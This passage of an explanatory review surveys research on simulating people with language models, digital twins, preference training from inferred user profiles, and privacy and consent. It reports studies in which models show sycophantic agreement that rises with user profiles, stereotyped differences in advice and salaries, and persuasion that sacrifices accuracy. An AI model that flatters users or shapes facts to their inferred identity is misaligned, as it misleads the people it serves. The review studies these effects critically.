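where $W$ (the Wasserstein distance) measures how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the answer scale to become the other. If 60% of people say yes to a question and 50% of simulated users do, a tenth of the answers would have to move, and the score is 0.9.

The simulated users scored 0.839 for the American population as a whole. For 59 of 60 demographic groups, they came closer to the group's opinions than the language models in the original OpinionQA study did. This result is weaker than it sounds because those models were already old when Zollo and colleagues made the comparison, and some margins were tiny. For people earning less than \$30,000, the simulated users scored 0.838, against 0.833 for ada, an early OpenAI model.

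The simulated users have no demographics, so Zollo and colleagues compared the same pool of answers with every group. That pool scored 0.833 for liberals and 0.817 for conservatives, although the two groups disagree about many things. A simulation can therefore score high without capturing what distinguishes one group from another.

More recent systems capture some of the differences between groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop and predicts how different groups answer surveys. The system predicted the direction of group differences correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, with a few examples in the prompt, reached 82.9% and 80.9%. A prediction of no difference counted as half right, so always predicting no difference would have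 scored 50%.

On questions held out from training, about 4.5% of a group's answers would have to change for the specialised system's prediction to match the survey. Using the country's overall result as the prediction for every group would have given an error of 5.6%, so most of the accuracy came from knowing the country's opinion. Knowing the group reduced the error by about a fifth. On entirely new questions, the two Claude models had errors of 3.7% and 3.3%, lower than the specialised system's 4.7%.

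Errors this small are good enough for many purposes. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) use simulated people to train an assistant that offers help unprompted. They checked that the personas' daily activities matched real time-use statistics, then used the simulated data to teach the assistant general patterns, such as the kinds of preference people have about interruptions. The assistant learns each user's own preferences from that user's feedback. Checking averages is appropriate here because the simulation supplies only general knowledge.

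### How much a profile explains

A simulator can miss individual differences because it uses the profile badly, or because the profile doesn't determine the answer. To separate these causes, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, first analysed human ratings without using a language model. They used regression on ten datasets of text ratings, such as how toxic a tweet was or how polite an email was, to calculate how much of the variation the raters' known characteristics could explain. These characteristics were mostly demographic, though a few datasets also included attitudes or habits.

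Profiles explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. Differences between the texts explained much more, up to about 70%, and a large part remained unexplained. Explaining 10% of the variation, near the top of the range for profiles, corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, which is about as good as language models' guesses at personality from Facebook posts. For the 2012 American presidential vote, by contrast, a profile that included political attitudes explained 72% of the variation.

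When Hu and Collier put the profiles into language models' prompts, the predictions followed the same pattern. On 21 questions from an American election survey, one of the best open models captured about 81% of the variation that the regression could explain, even though only the regression had been fitted to real answers. Where the regression explained less than 10% of the variation in answers, the model's predictions often explained none. The models are now old, and a better one might find combinations of characteristics that a simple regression misses, so the regression isn't a strict upper limit on how well a model can predict answers.

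A person's vote follows closely from their opinion of the parties. Their choice between two descriptions of a novel is probably more like their rating of an email, where most of the variation comes from the text and things no questionnaire covered.

The obvious response is to use a much richer profile, as digital twins do. A digital twin is a model given extensive data about one real person so that it can answer new questions in that person's place. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this approach with 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and other matters. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's complete answers and had it respond as that person in new studies. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation.

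Accuracy here is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. GPT-4.1 scored 0.746 when given only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Nearly 90% of the twins' improvement over random answers therefore came from GPT-4.1's general knowledge of people.

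The data helps more when judged by the correlation between twins' and people's answers, which measures whether people who score higher on a question also have twins that score higher. This correlation rose from 0.145 with demographics alone to 0.197 with the full answers, which is still low.

Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't solve the problem. The best correlation in any configuration was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. Peng and colleagues also trained a separate conventional machine-learning model for each outcome, using up to 650 participants' real answers to the new question. Even with this advantage, the correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of what people answered in the new studies apparently can't be predicted from the 500 earlier answers with current methods.

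### Flattened groups

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson warned that when language models replace human participants, they can give members of identity groups views that those people don't hold (misportrayal) and make them seem more alike than they are (flattening). Hu and Collier suggest that flattening occurs partly because the facts in a typical profile describe groups, and a model may treat each group as if it had a single opinion.

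Peng and colleagues found signs of both, even though their twins were given far more than group labels. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were almost twice as far from those of the people they represented as from those of the demographics-only version. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Their answers also tended to be more favourable to technology than people's, for example more accepting of hiring algorithms.

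Some flattening is unavoidable, however. The cruder simulator made fewer errors by picking the period for everybody, and the same applies to answers on a scale. When the available information correlates with people's answers at $r$, the predictions with the smallest squared error have only $r$ times the spread of the real answers, or a fifth of it when $r$ is 0.2. Peng and colleagues propose the spread of twins' answers as one measure of progress, but a twin could do well on that measure alone by adding random variation, which would make its answers less accurate.

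### When simulation works better

The results are much better when the new questions resemble the information already available. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey that has run since 1984. They gave each twin up to 766 of the person's answers and had it predict 183 others. The table compares one of their models, Qwen 3 without explicit reasoning, with Peng and colleagues' GPT-4.1.

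| Information about the person | Accuracy, American twins | Correlation, American twins | Accuracy, German twins | Correlation, German twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.65–0.66 | 0 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 0.706 | 0.265 |
| Hundreds of answers | 0.748 | 0.197 | 0.762 | 0.504 |

In their best configurations, accuracy reached 0.788 and the correlation 0.59. This is good evidence that a model can use a long personal record. But Kinzinger and Hartmann divided one survey's questions at random, so the model predicted answers to questions from the same survey that supplied its information. About two thirds of these questions concerned migration, housing, work or income, where one fact often implies another. Fewer than 4% concerned attitudes, values or personality. Peng and colleagues' new studies are closer to GRAVITY's task, which is to predict a taste from unrelated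 information.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that, with all the information available, the model was more accurate when it received the person's original questions and answers than when it received a written summary. Gemma 4 without explicit reasoning had an accuracy of 0.773 with the original answers and 0.725 with the summary. Neither format consistently made the model better at telling people apart. GRAVITY's short paragraph about a reader's values may reduce accuracy in the same way.

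The best-known favourable result comes from long interviews. In the project behind *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and put the transcripts into a model's prompt. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the participants were representative of the American population in age, gender, race, region, education and political ideology. The interviews included follow-up questions based on the participants' answers.

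Two weeks later, the participants answered the same survey questions again. The researchers divided each simulated person's accuracy by the real person's consistency. If a woman repeats 80% of her answers and the model correctly predicts 66% of her original answers, the score is about 0.83. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that simulations based on interviews averaged this score on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey. Adding survey answers raised the average to 0.86, while demographics alone gave 0.74. For economic games, which involve decisions about money, the score was 0.66.

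The interviews improved the result by about nine points over demographics. A model can predict many survey answers from what most people think, so the figure of 0.83 doesn't mean that the model recovered 83% of what makes someone different from other people. Peng and colleagues add that the data aren't public, which makes it hard to check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. They also point out that the project calculated its correlations across questions for each person. If nearly everyone rates family as very important and wealth as less so, the answers of a twin that gives the average response to each question will correlate well with almost anyone's.

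Researchers can also simulate only the easier answers and ask the person for the rest. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for crowdworkers only when the model gave its predicted answer a probability above 75%. It answered 51.1% of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, and the workers were asked the others. A developer could label preference pairs in the same way, keeping the model's high-probability predictions of Helena's choices and asking her about the remaining pairs.

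## Effects on the tuned model and its users

Preference training can change a model's manner as well as its fit to people's tastes, even when people supply all the labels. Participants in PRISM-X preferred the two tuned models to the two untuned ones. Kirk and colleagues also compared the models' behaviour by having GPT-5.4 score the models' replies from 1 to 10 on four traits, including sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and relationship-seeking (acting as a friend rather than a tool).

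| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |
| Specificity | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | no clear effect | – |

The third column shows how much participants' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose with each trait when length and the other traits stayed the same. The tuned models' average rating was about 7 points higher than the untuned models'. If these associations are causal, sycophancy might explain about a sixth of that lead and specificity about a third.

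Synthetic labels can't be the only cause of sycophancy, since this training used people's own ratings. Kirk and colleagues describe a cycle in which people reward a trait, training strengthens it, and later feedback contains more of it. They analyse the two tuned models as one group, so their results don't show whether tuning to an individual adds more flattery than pooled tuning does.

Within conversations, participants' flattery affected the models more than the models' flattery affected participants. When a participant's sycophancy score was one point higher, the model's next score tended to be 0.15 points higher, compared with 0.06 points in the other direction.

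### What makes a model agree too readily

Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses or fails to challenge a claim it should question. They built 3,298 test messages, each designed to elicit agreement with a particular invented user, and recorded beforehand whether the claim in each message was valid. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched the majority of three human raters, all co-authors, on 92% of 299 examples.

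They looked for the source of such agreement in three places, starting with human preference data. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworkers' choices, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The Chatbot Arena data fit this conclusion poorly, because the gap in favour of agreement was 14.2 points for valid factual claims but 23.4 points for invalid claims about morals and relationships. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral claims was −2.3 points, so much depends on who judges and how researchers put the question. The analysis also didn't train a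 model on the labels, and PRISM-X suggests that training can turn people's mild preferences into a measurable change in the model's behaviour.

The second possible source is the LLM judge, which matters more for profile-grounded pairs because a model decides their labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Claude Opus then wrote grading instructions for each value, and those for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", although the request had not mentioned agreement.

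For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second. It was 37.9% with a neutral judge, so emphasising these values added only 2 percentage points. Among twenty randomly selected values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that a judge's instructions can make a model agree too much, but the researchers found these values by searching for that effect.

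GRAVITY's labels reward agreement more directly, since the scene that fits the reader's inferred view is always labelled as preferred. This may do little harm in a book description, but if the same model answered questions about money or health, its answers might also support whatever the user already believes. GRAVITY's scores measure how appealing its texts are and how close they stay to the originals, so they wouldn't detect this problem.

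### Profiles in deployed assistants

Kirk and colleagues write that deployed assistants commonly get user information into the prompt through custom instructions that users write, or through a memory system that retrieves and summarises earlier conversations. Google's 2026 documentation for Gemini Enterprise, cited in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covers user profiles, saved memories and connected data sources. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini can also use a person's web search history, and that Meta's AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

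These accounts describe the information a model receives when it answers. They don't establish whether any developer has also trained a commercial assistant on preference pairs built from user profiles.

In their third experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested profiles in the prompt by giving 14 models the same test messages, preceded by different material. The long conversations in the table contained about 32,000 tokens.

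| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 |
| A long conversation with some personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Somebody else's profile | little change |
| A long technical conversation | −1.5 |

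Without any added material, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 14% for users who seemed open to disagreement and 34% for those who didn't. Across all levels of openness, it was about 22%, so the user's own profile increased it by roughly a third. The rate rose for all 14 models, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Because the users were invented and the messages were designed to invite agreement, these figures measure how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often the problem occurs in daily use.

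Jain and colleagues used real chat histories from 38 students at American colleges, who each asked a chatbot about 90 of their ordinary questions over two weeks. The researchers then had several models answer requests for personal advice, with and without a memory profile based on the student's conversations. With the profile, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1.

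Two of the models also wrote political explanations, and the students rated how closely these reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, in which case the ratings rose by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

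An accurate profile helps a model choose a suitable novel, but it also gives the model a view to agree with, so correcting a profile could increase sycophancy. When Wang and colleagues reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides. They seem to have drawn these cases from answers that were already sycophantic, so the figure is evidence that the profile caused the one-sidedness, but it doesn't measure how common one-sided answers are.

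### Different answers for different groups

A profile can also reduce the range of advice a person gets. Wang and colleagues combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice and collected every suggestion the models made for each request. They worked out which suggestions would be useful to each user and calculated the share of those that each model offered. GPT-5.4 offered 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34% with one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell from 86% to 40%. The useful suggestions that disappeared varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, partly along stereotypical lines.

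A shorter list of suggestions can be a benefit of personalisation, but the measure excludes suggestions that didn't suit the user, so the missing ones weren't simply irrelevant. A language model decided which suggestions counted as useful, though human annotators agreed with about 84% of the decisions they checked.

When models had both a profile and memories, asking them to consider first whether they needed the profile raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant personal references from 16 to 91 out of 100. The same instruction raised GPT-5.4 Mini's share of useful suggestions only from 39% to 45%, far below the 87% it reached without personal information. Models can apparently stop mentioning a profile much more easily than they can stop it from affecting their advice.

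A user's personal information can change which facts a model presents first. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) describes answers about the US-Mexico border that opened with either enforcement or geography. Users who got enforcement first were 39 years old on average, compared with 21 for those who got geography first. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler comparisons, such as likening border documents to a library card. Leading with enforcement for older users changes the political emphasis, whereas simpler explanations for teenagers may be sensible.

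Models can adapt their answers to a user's identity even without an explicit profile. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) studied how models respond to signs of identity in people's writing. The models applied different standards of care to people of different ethnicities with the same symptoms and recommended lower salaries for non-White job applicants. Their answers to factual questions were more likely to lean conservative for older users and liberal for younger ones.

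The size of such effects depends on how the model learns who the user is. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), stating the user's characteristics in their message had a strong influence, while names and conversation histories produced different patterns. A test that uses only names could therefore miss a bias that appears when a profile gives the user's age and gender, as GRAVITY's profiles do.

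Tuning might make these differences larger, because GRAVITY trains the model to rely on the profile, including any stereotypes behind the labels. The prompting experiments make this plausible, but measuring it would require comparing the answers for each group before and after tuning.

### Informing readers and persuading them

If the lighthouse novel includes a quarrel over whether Clara may keep the lamp, mentioning it helps Helena choose a book she'd enjoy. But she might also click if the quarrel were invented, so a developer who trains only for engagement can't tell the two cases apart.

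Matching a message to someone's personality may make it more persuasive, but this is less certain than early results suggested. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* covers seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, in which personalised messages from ChatGPT had significantly more influence than unpersonalised ones.

Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) got mixed results in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. In their first study, 189 people compared messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination. GPT-4 had written the messages for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Matching messages to personality worked in only one of the four combinations of trait and topic. Participants generally preferred the down-to-earth vaccine message, whatever their personality.

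The personality instructions had changed the content as well as the style. The smartwatch message for conventional people mentioned payments and health data, while the one for open people called the watch a "creative extension of your individuality". In a second study, Xu and colleagues required both versions to mention the same product features, and matching then worked across several traits and topics. A similar test of GRAVITY could require the descriptions to mention the same plot points, which would separate the effect of choosing better facts from the effect of matching the style better.

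Xu and colleagues measured personality with a questionnaire. Inferred traits would make matching less effective, since at a correlation of 0.3 they are right for only about 60% of people. If a matched message gains as much as a mismatched one loses, the average benefit is

$$0.6\,m - 0.4\,m = 0.2\,m$$

where $m$ is the benefit of a correct match. Four fifths of the benefit disappears. The assumption that a mismatch does harm has some support from *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), where falsely personalised donation appeals consistently did worse than generic ones. Correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one of the two studies.

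The gain is even smaller for political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults talked with models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 issues. The researchers personalised the models through prompts, SFT and a reward model that used information about the participant. On average, personalisation moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

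Telling the model to provide information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If a developer rewards engagement, false but appealing details may therefore be a bigger danger than precise psychological targeting.

Advertising results also suggest that general appeal matters. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found that people chose AI ads written for their personality about as often as ads by human experts (51.1% of the time). When the AI ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority, people chose them 59.1% of the time. Both comparisons are with human-written ads, so they don't measure the benefit of matching an ad to the reader's personality.

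People respond strongly when an assistant shares their opinions. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. The model argued for or against a position in an extroverted or introverted manner. Participants found it more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but matching their personality had little or no effect. Training a model on such judgements would mainly reward it for agreeing with users.

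High ratings don't necessarily lead to action, though. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes studies of conversations about charitable giving in which changing the model's emotional language and personality affected trust and empathy but didn't consistently affect donations. The rankings in GRAVITY's human study also don't show whether people would have bought the books.

### How a guess could confirm itself

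Many online services learn from clicks. If a bookseller combined this with inferred profiles, a mistaken value could strengthen itself:

1. GPT-4o reads Helena's remark about the bakery and infers that she values freedom.
2. The model writes a description that emphasises Clara's independence.
3. Helena clicks on it because it is livelier than the publisher's text.
4. The system counts her click as evidence that she values freedom.
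5. Her profile now states this value with more confidence, and later descriptions emphasise it more.

Researchers have measured parts of this loop separately. The inference in step 1 is often wrong when checked against people's own answers. Wang and colleagues reversed profiles and showed that a stated preference can control the text, as in step 2. For step 3, readers in GRAVITY's human study preferred the rewritten descriptions, and Eder and colleagues found that people approve of shared opinions. But none of these experiments fed a person's clicks back into her profile, so they don't show how often steps 4 and 5 happen or how far the error would grow.

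Probability theory shows why step 4 is a mistake. A click should change the odds that the inferred value is right (the chance that it's right divided by the chance that it's wrong) as follows:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{click} \mid \text{value right})}{P(\text{click} \mid \text{value wrong})}$$

Suppose the system is 60% sure that Helena values freedom, which gives odds of 1.5, and that she would click on the rewritten description 87% of the time if she does and 79% of the time if she doesn't, because most of its appeal comes from livelier writing. One click should then multiply the odds by only 1.1 (87/79), raising the system's confidence from 60% to 62%. If the system wrongly assumed a 13% chance of a click when she doesn't value freedom, its confidence would rise to 91%.

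After five clicks, the correct figure would be 71%, while the overconfident system would be almost certain. Even 71% is correct only if the clicks are independent. If Helena simply likes lively writing, the later clicks add little evidence.

A better test would occasionally show Helena two equally lively descriptions, one about Clara's independence and the other about Clara's loyalty to her father. Suppose Helena would choose independence 70% of the time if the inferred value were right and 30% of the time if it were wrong. If she chose independence once, the system's confidence in the inferred value would rise from 60% to 78%. If she chose loyalty, it would fall to 39%. Either choice would also give the developer a preference pair that Helena had labelled herself.

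## Whether inferred values may stand in for a user's own

When Helena chooses between two descriptions herself, the developer learns her preference and also has her word for it. A guess can match the preference but not the word. Critics of profile-grounded pairs could argue that this matters:

1. Personalisation is worthwhile because it serves the user's preferences.
2. A profile-grounded label records a model's estimate of those preferences.
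3. The user has neither stated nor confirmed the estimate.
4. So the reason for personalising doesn't extend to such labels until someone has checked them.

The second and third premises describe how GRAVITY treats its Amazon readers. People can reasonably disagree about the first premise and about the step to the conclusion, which depends on why preferences matter. If they matter because they show what would please Helena, a correct guess is as good as her answer, and testing the guesses on a sample of readers may be enough. But if Helena has authority over what counts as her own view, a guess lacks that authority even when it's right.

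Each idea is plausible in different situations. A friend who knows your taste can buy you a novel without asking, but he can't fill in your ballot, even if he knows exactly how you would vote.

### Annotators and recommender systems

Ordinary preference training already relies on the judgments of people other than the users. *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) quotes researchers at OpenAI who acknowledged that their labellers hadn't written the prompts and might have misjudged what the users wanted. If paid labellers can judge answers for every user, then arguably a model that has read sixty of Helena's reviews can judge them for her.

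But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that annotators normally judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than report what they would like as users. Their choices are evidence of what that standard requires. The label on the scenes with Ana and Paulo is a claim about Helena, which an annotator doesn't make by marking an answer as unhelpful.

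Still, Helena didn't agree to the annotators' standard either. The objection therefore gives no reason to think that an unpersonalised model respects her more.

Recommender systems are a closer precedent because they infer individual tastes that users mostly haven't stated. But a shop that recommends historical novels shows Helena a list, which she can ignore. GRAVITY rewrites the description, so she can't tell what has changed unless she also sees the original. A shop can also base its recommendations on her past purchases, without inferring anything about her religion.

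The precedent is disputed, since critics have long argued that recommender systems reduce people's autonomy. *Personalisation within bounds* also warns against "value profiling" from everyday remarks. It describes a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and a remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. GPT-4o makes the same kind of inference when it takes a remark about a bakery as evidence of a belief in freedom.

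### Preferences that form when someone asks

Helena may have no preference between two descriptions until she sees them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct many preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. In their proposed model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where she can, and then decides. Helena might find the description of the period more informative and the description of the romance more moving, and work out which quality matters more to her only when she compares the two.

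If a user has not yet formed a preference, GPT-4o can't have misread it and can at most predict the one she would form. This weakens the objection about accuracy but strengthens the one about authority, because the label replaces her own judgment. Few people would mind that for sentence length, but many would mind it for whether religion or science should have the last word, which is one of GRAVITY's statements.

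A person weighing two options can find them good in such different ways that the person neither prefers one nor considers them equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. A preference pair always marks one option as preferred, so someone who can't choose and someone who is certain may produce identical training data.

Even people's own statements of their preferences can benefit from review. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions they had written for an AI model two years earlier. Of the 530 participants, 92% agreed that the text still represented their preferences, yet 47% edited it when given the chance. Most edits were small, and some only corrected the wording. These people were revising their own words, whereas GRAVITY's Amazon readers never saw what a model had written about them.

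### When the user's own answer isn't enough

The first premise can fail even when the user has confirmed her preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who observed that people's preferences adapt to the options available to them. A woman who grew up among people who disapproved of working wives may sincerely agree that it is almost certain to cause problems if a wife earns more than her husband. A label based on her answer would be accurate, but it would train the model on a view her circumstances may have forced on her.

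A developer could instead try to serve the preferences she would have if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a partial solution, because it works when someone is mistaken about a fact but not when her values change. It also makes the original problem worse, because someone has to infer the better-informed preference, which is one more value she hasn't stated. A developer who overrides her answer on these grounds claims more authority over her than one who uses GRAVITY.

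Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant should follow the standards of its role. In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's values for certain, doesn't apply preferences from one context to another without good reason, and leaves hard choices to the person. Under these standards, an assistant may infer a person's values as long as it treats the inferences as guesses. GRAVITY's labels don't indicate uncertainty, although a system could still ask the user before acting on them.

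They also accept that optimising for preferences can be reasonable in narrow settings such as travel planning or buying groceries, where people readily trade one value for another. Choosing a novel seems to be such a setting, but GRAVITY brings in opinions about religion, authority and the role of women, and people are less willing to trade values of this kind.

### Better than the average

A rough guess at a user's values may serve neglected groups better than a model that follows the majority. Suppose nine in ten readers prefer description A and the rest prefer B. The table compares a model that writes A for everyone with two sets of guesses, each right for 70% of readers overall.

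| Method | Right for the majority | Right for the minority | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description A for everybody | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Guesses, equally accurate for both groups | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Guesses, less accurate for the minority | 75% | 25% | 70% |

The minority gains in both cases, even though overall accuracy falls. *Personalisation within bounds* predicts similar benefits for people with disabilities, speakers of neglected dialects and people whose values differ from those of developers and crowdworkers. It also describes giving feedback as unpaid work, which could fall mainly on the people the standard model serves worst. A rule that developers must always ask users could therefore burden those people the most.

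This is a strong reply, but the third row is probably more realistic than the second. Peng and colleagues' digital twins, for example, were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. In the third row, three quarters of the minority still get description A, and their profiles also wrongly list it as their own taste.

Developers can also consult some of the people affected, instead of using an average or guessing each person's values. For judgements about harmful content, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing annotators from the people most directly affected, who also tend to know more about the harm. A bookseller could similarly ask some readers from a neglected group and use their answers to improve the descriptions for that group, without attributing a belief to anyone who hadn't expressed it.

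### Does synthetic data protect privacy?

Synthetic data can reduce the need for private records, as it does in FSPO's training, where the users are fictional. GRAVITY instead starts from real people's reviews and adds 150 judgements about each person's values. These judgements may be more sensitive than the reviews.

Synthetic data based on real people can come with a formal guarantee. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* describes a method that first learns from private human preferences under differential privacy, then combines the result with public prompts to generate new pairs. In its basic form, differential privacy requires that

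$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

where $M$ is the randomised procedure, $D$ and $D'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record, $S$ is any set of possible results and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. The smaller $\varepsilon$ is, the less the result can depend on any one record.

Differential privacy protects users by limiting how much one person's record can change the output, and this limit conflicts with personalisation. Making the data synthetic does not provide that protection by itself. Suppose that one record contains everything about Helena, and that without it the procedure would label the period description as her choice half the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding her record can move that probability only to somewhere between 45% and 55%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the range is 18% to 82%, so the label can reflect her taste more closely but she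 has less protection. Differentially private pairs can therefore teach a model what groups of people like, but under a strict guarantee the model can learn very little from them about Helena.

### Which methods people accept

Kirk and colleagues asked the PRISM-X participants about six ways to personalise an AI model. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that each method would be useful, that it would let them keep control, and that they would be comfortable with it. The scores below are calculated from the published regression results.

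| What the model uses | Overall | Useful | Keeps control | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions the user wrote | 76 | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of its answers | 73 | 74 | 70 | 75 |
| Full chat history | 64 | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Demographics | 61 | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements, by camera | 36 | 41 | 34 | 32 |

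Kirk and colleagues call the first two methods active and the other four passive. The active methods averaged 74.2 and the passive ones 52.5. Leaving out the camera, which has little to do with reading someone's reviews, would raise the passive average to about 58 and narrow the gap by about a quarter.

Chat history is the closest match to GRAVITY's use of reviews. Participants scored it almost as high as their own ratings of answers for usefulness, but 12 points lower for control. They seem to distinguish between a method that works and one that leaves them in charge, which is also the distinction behind the argument from authority.

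The survey is limited evidence about inferred values. The item on psychological characteristics covers mood and mental health as well as personality, which may have lowered its score. The demographics item describes a model that "receives" the information, so it could include details users supply themselves. No item mentioned religion, politics or synthetic preference pairs. Participants had just spent most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem more normal. The score of 50 for psychological profiling is the middle of the scale, so on average people were divided or unsure about it rather than firmly against it.

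Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, draw a similar distinction between explicit signals, which involve the user actively and reflectively, and implicit ones, which leave the user passive. They consider profiling more likely with implicit signals, but add that explicit ratings can reinforce selection bias more.

### Three guesses compared

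Suppose a model guesses that Helena likes long sentences. If it's wrong, she can see that and ask for shorter ones, losing a minute at most. *Personalisation within bounds* suggests giving users complete freedom over tone and style, since these create few risks. For such details, a guess that she can easily change seems a reasonable starting point, and asking about each one would be a nuisance.

Suppose the model infers from her reviews of convent novels that she is devout. She may never notice the inference, because a description that emphasises faith doesn't explain why it does so. The guess can also do harm when it's right. If she has left her family's religion and shares an account with her parents, descriptions that suit her actual beliefs could expose her. Improving the model's accuracy would make this worse, so the developer needs her permission before the model infers her beliefs,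 and letting her correct the inference afterwards isn't enough.

In the third case, the model infers that she distrusts the government and uses this when she asks about a vaccine. Even her permission wouldn't justify changing the medical facts it gives her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that an assistant giving health advice should follow the standards for good health advice, which don't vary with the patient's politics. Her views might reasonably affect which sources the assistant cites first or how it explains them, but it should still tell her about the same risks and benefits as anyone else.

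Voting advice is different because a user's stated political views can be the right basis for it. A service can properly ask Helena about twenty issues and compare her answers with the parties' positions. If it instead inferred her answers from her book reviews, it would in effect guess her party and then recommend that party to her. She would also lose the chance to change her mind while answering the questions.

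*Personalisation within bounds* proposes three tiers of rules that fit these cases fairly well. Model providers must block content that is very likely to be illegal. Providers of models or applications may add further limits and requirements, such as presenting several viewpoints on contentious topics. Within those bounds, users decide their own preferences. An inferred value fits the third tier only if the user can accept or reject it. Some uses of political views belong in the second tier, where a user's preference can't override the rule. Singh and colleagues avoided the harder cases by leaving politics and values out of FSPO.

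### Inferred beliefs in European and Californian law

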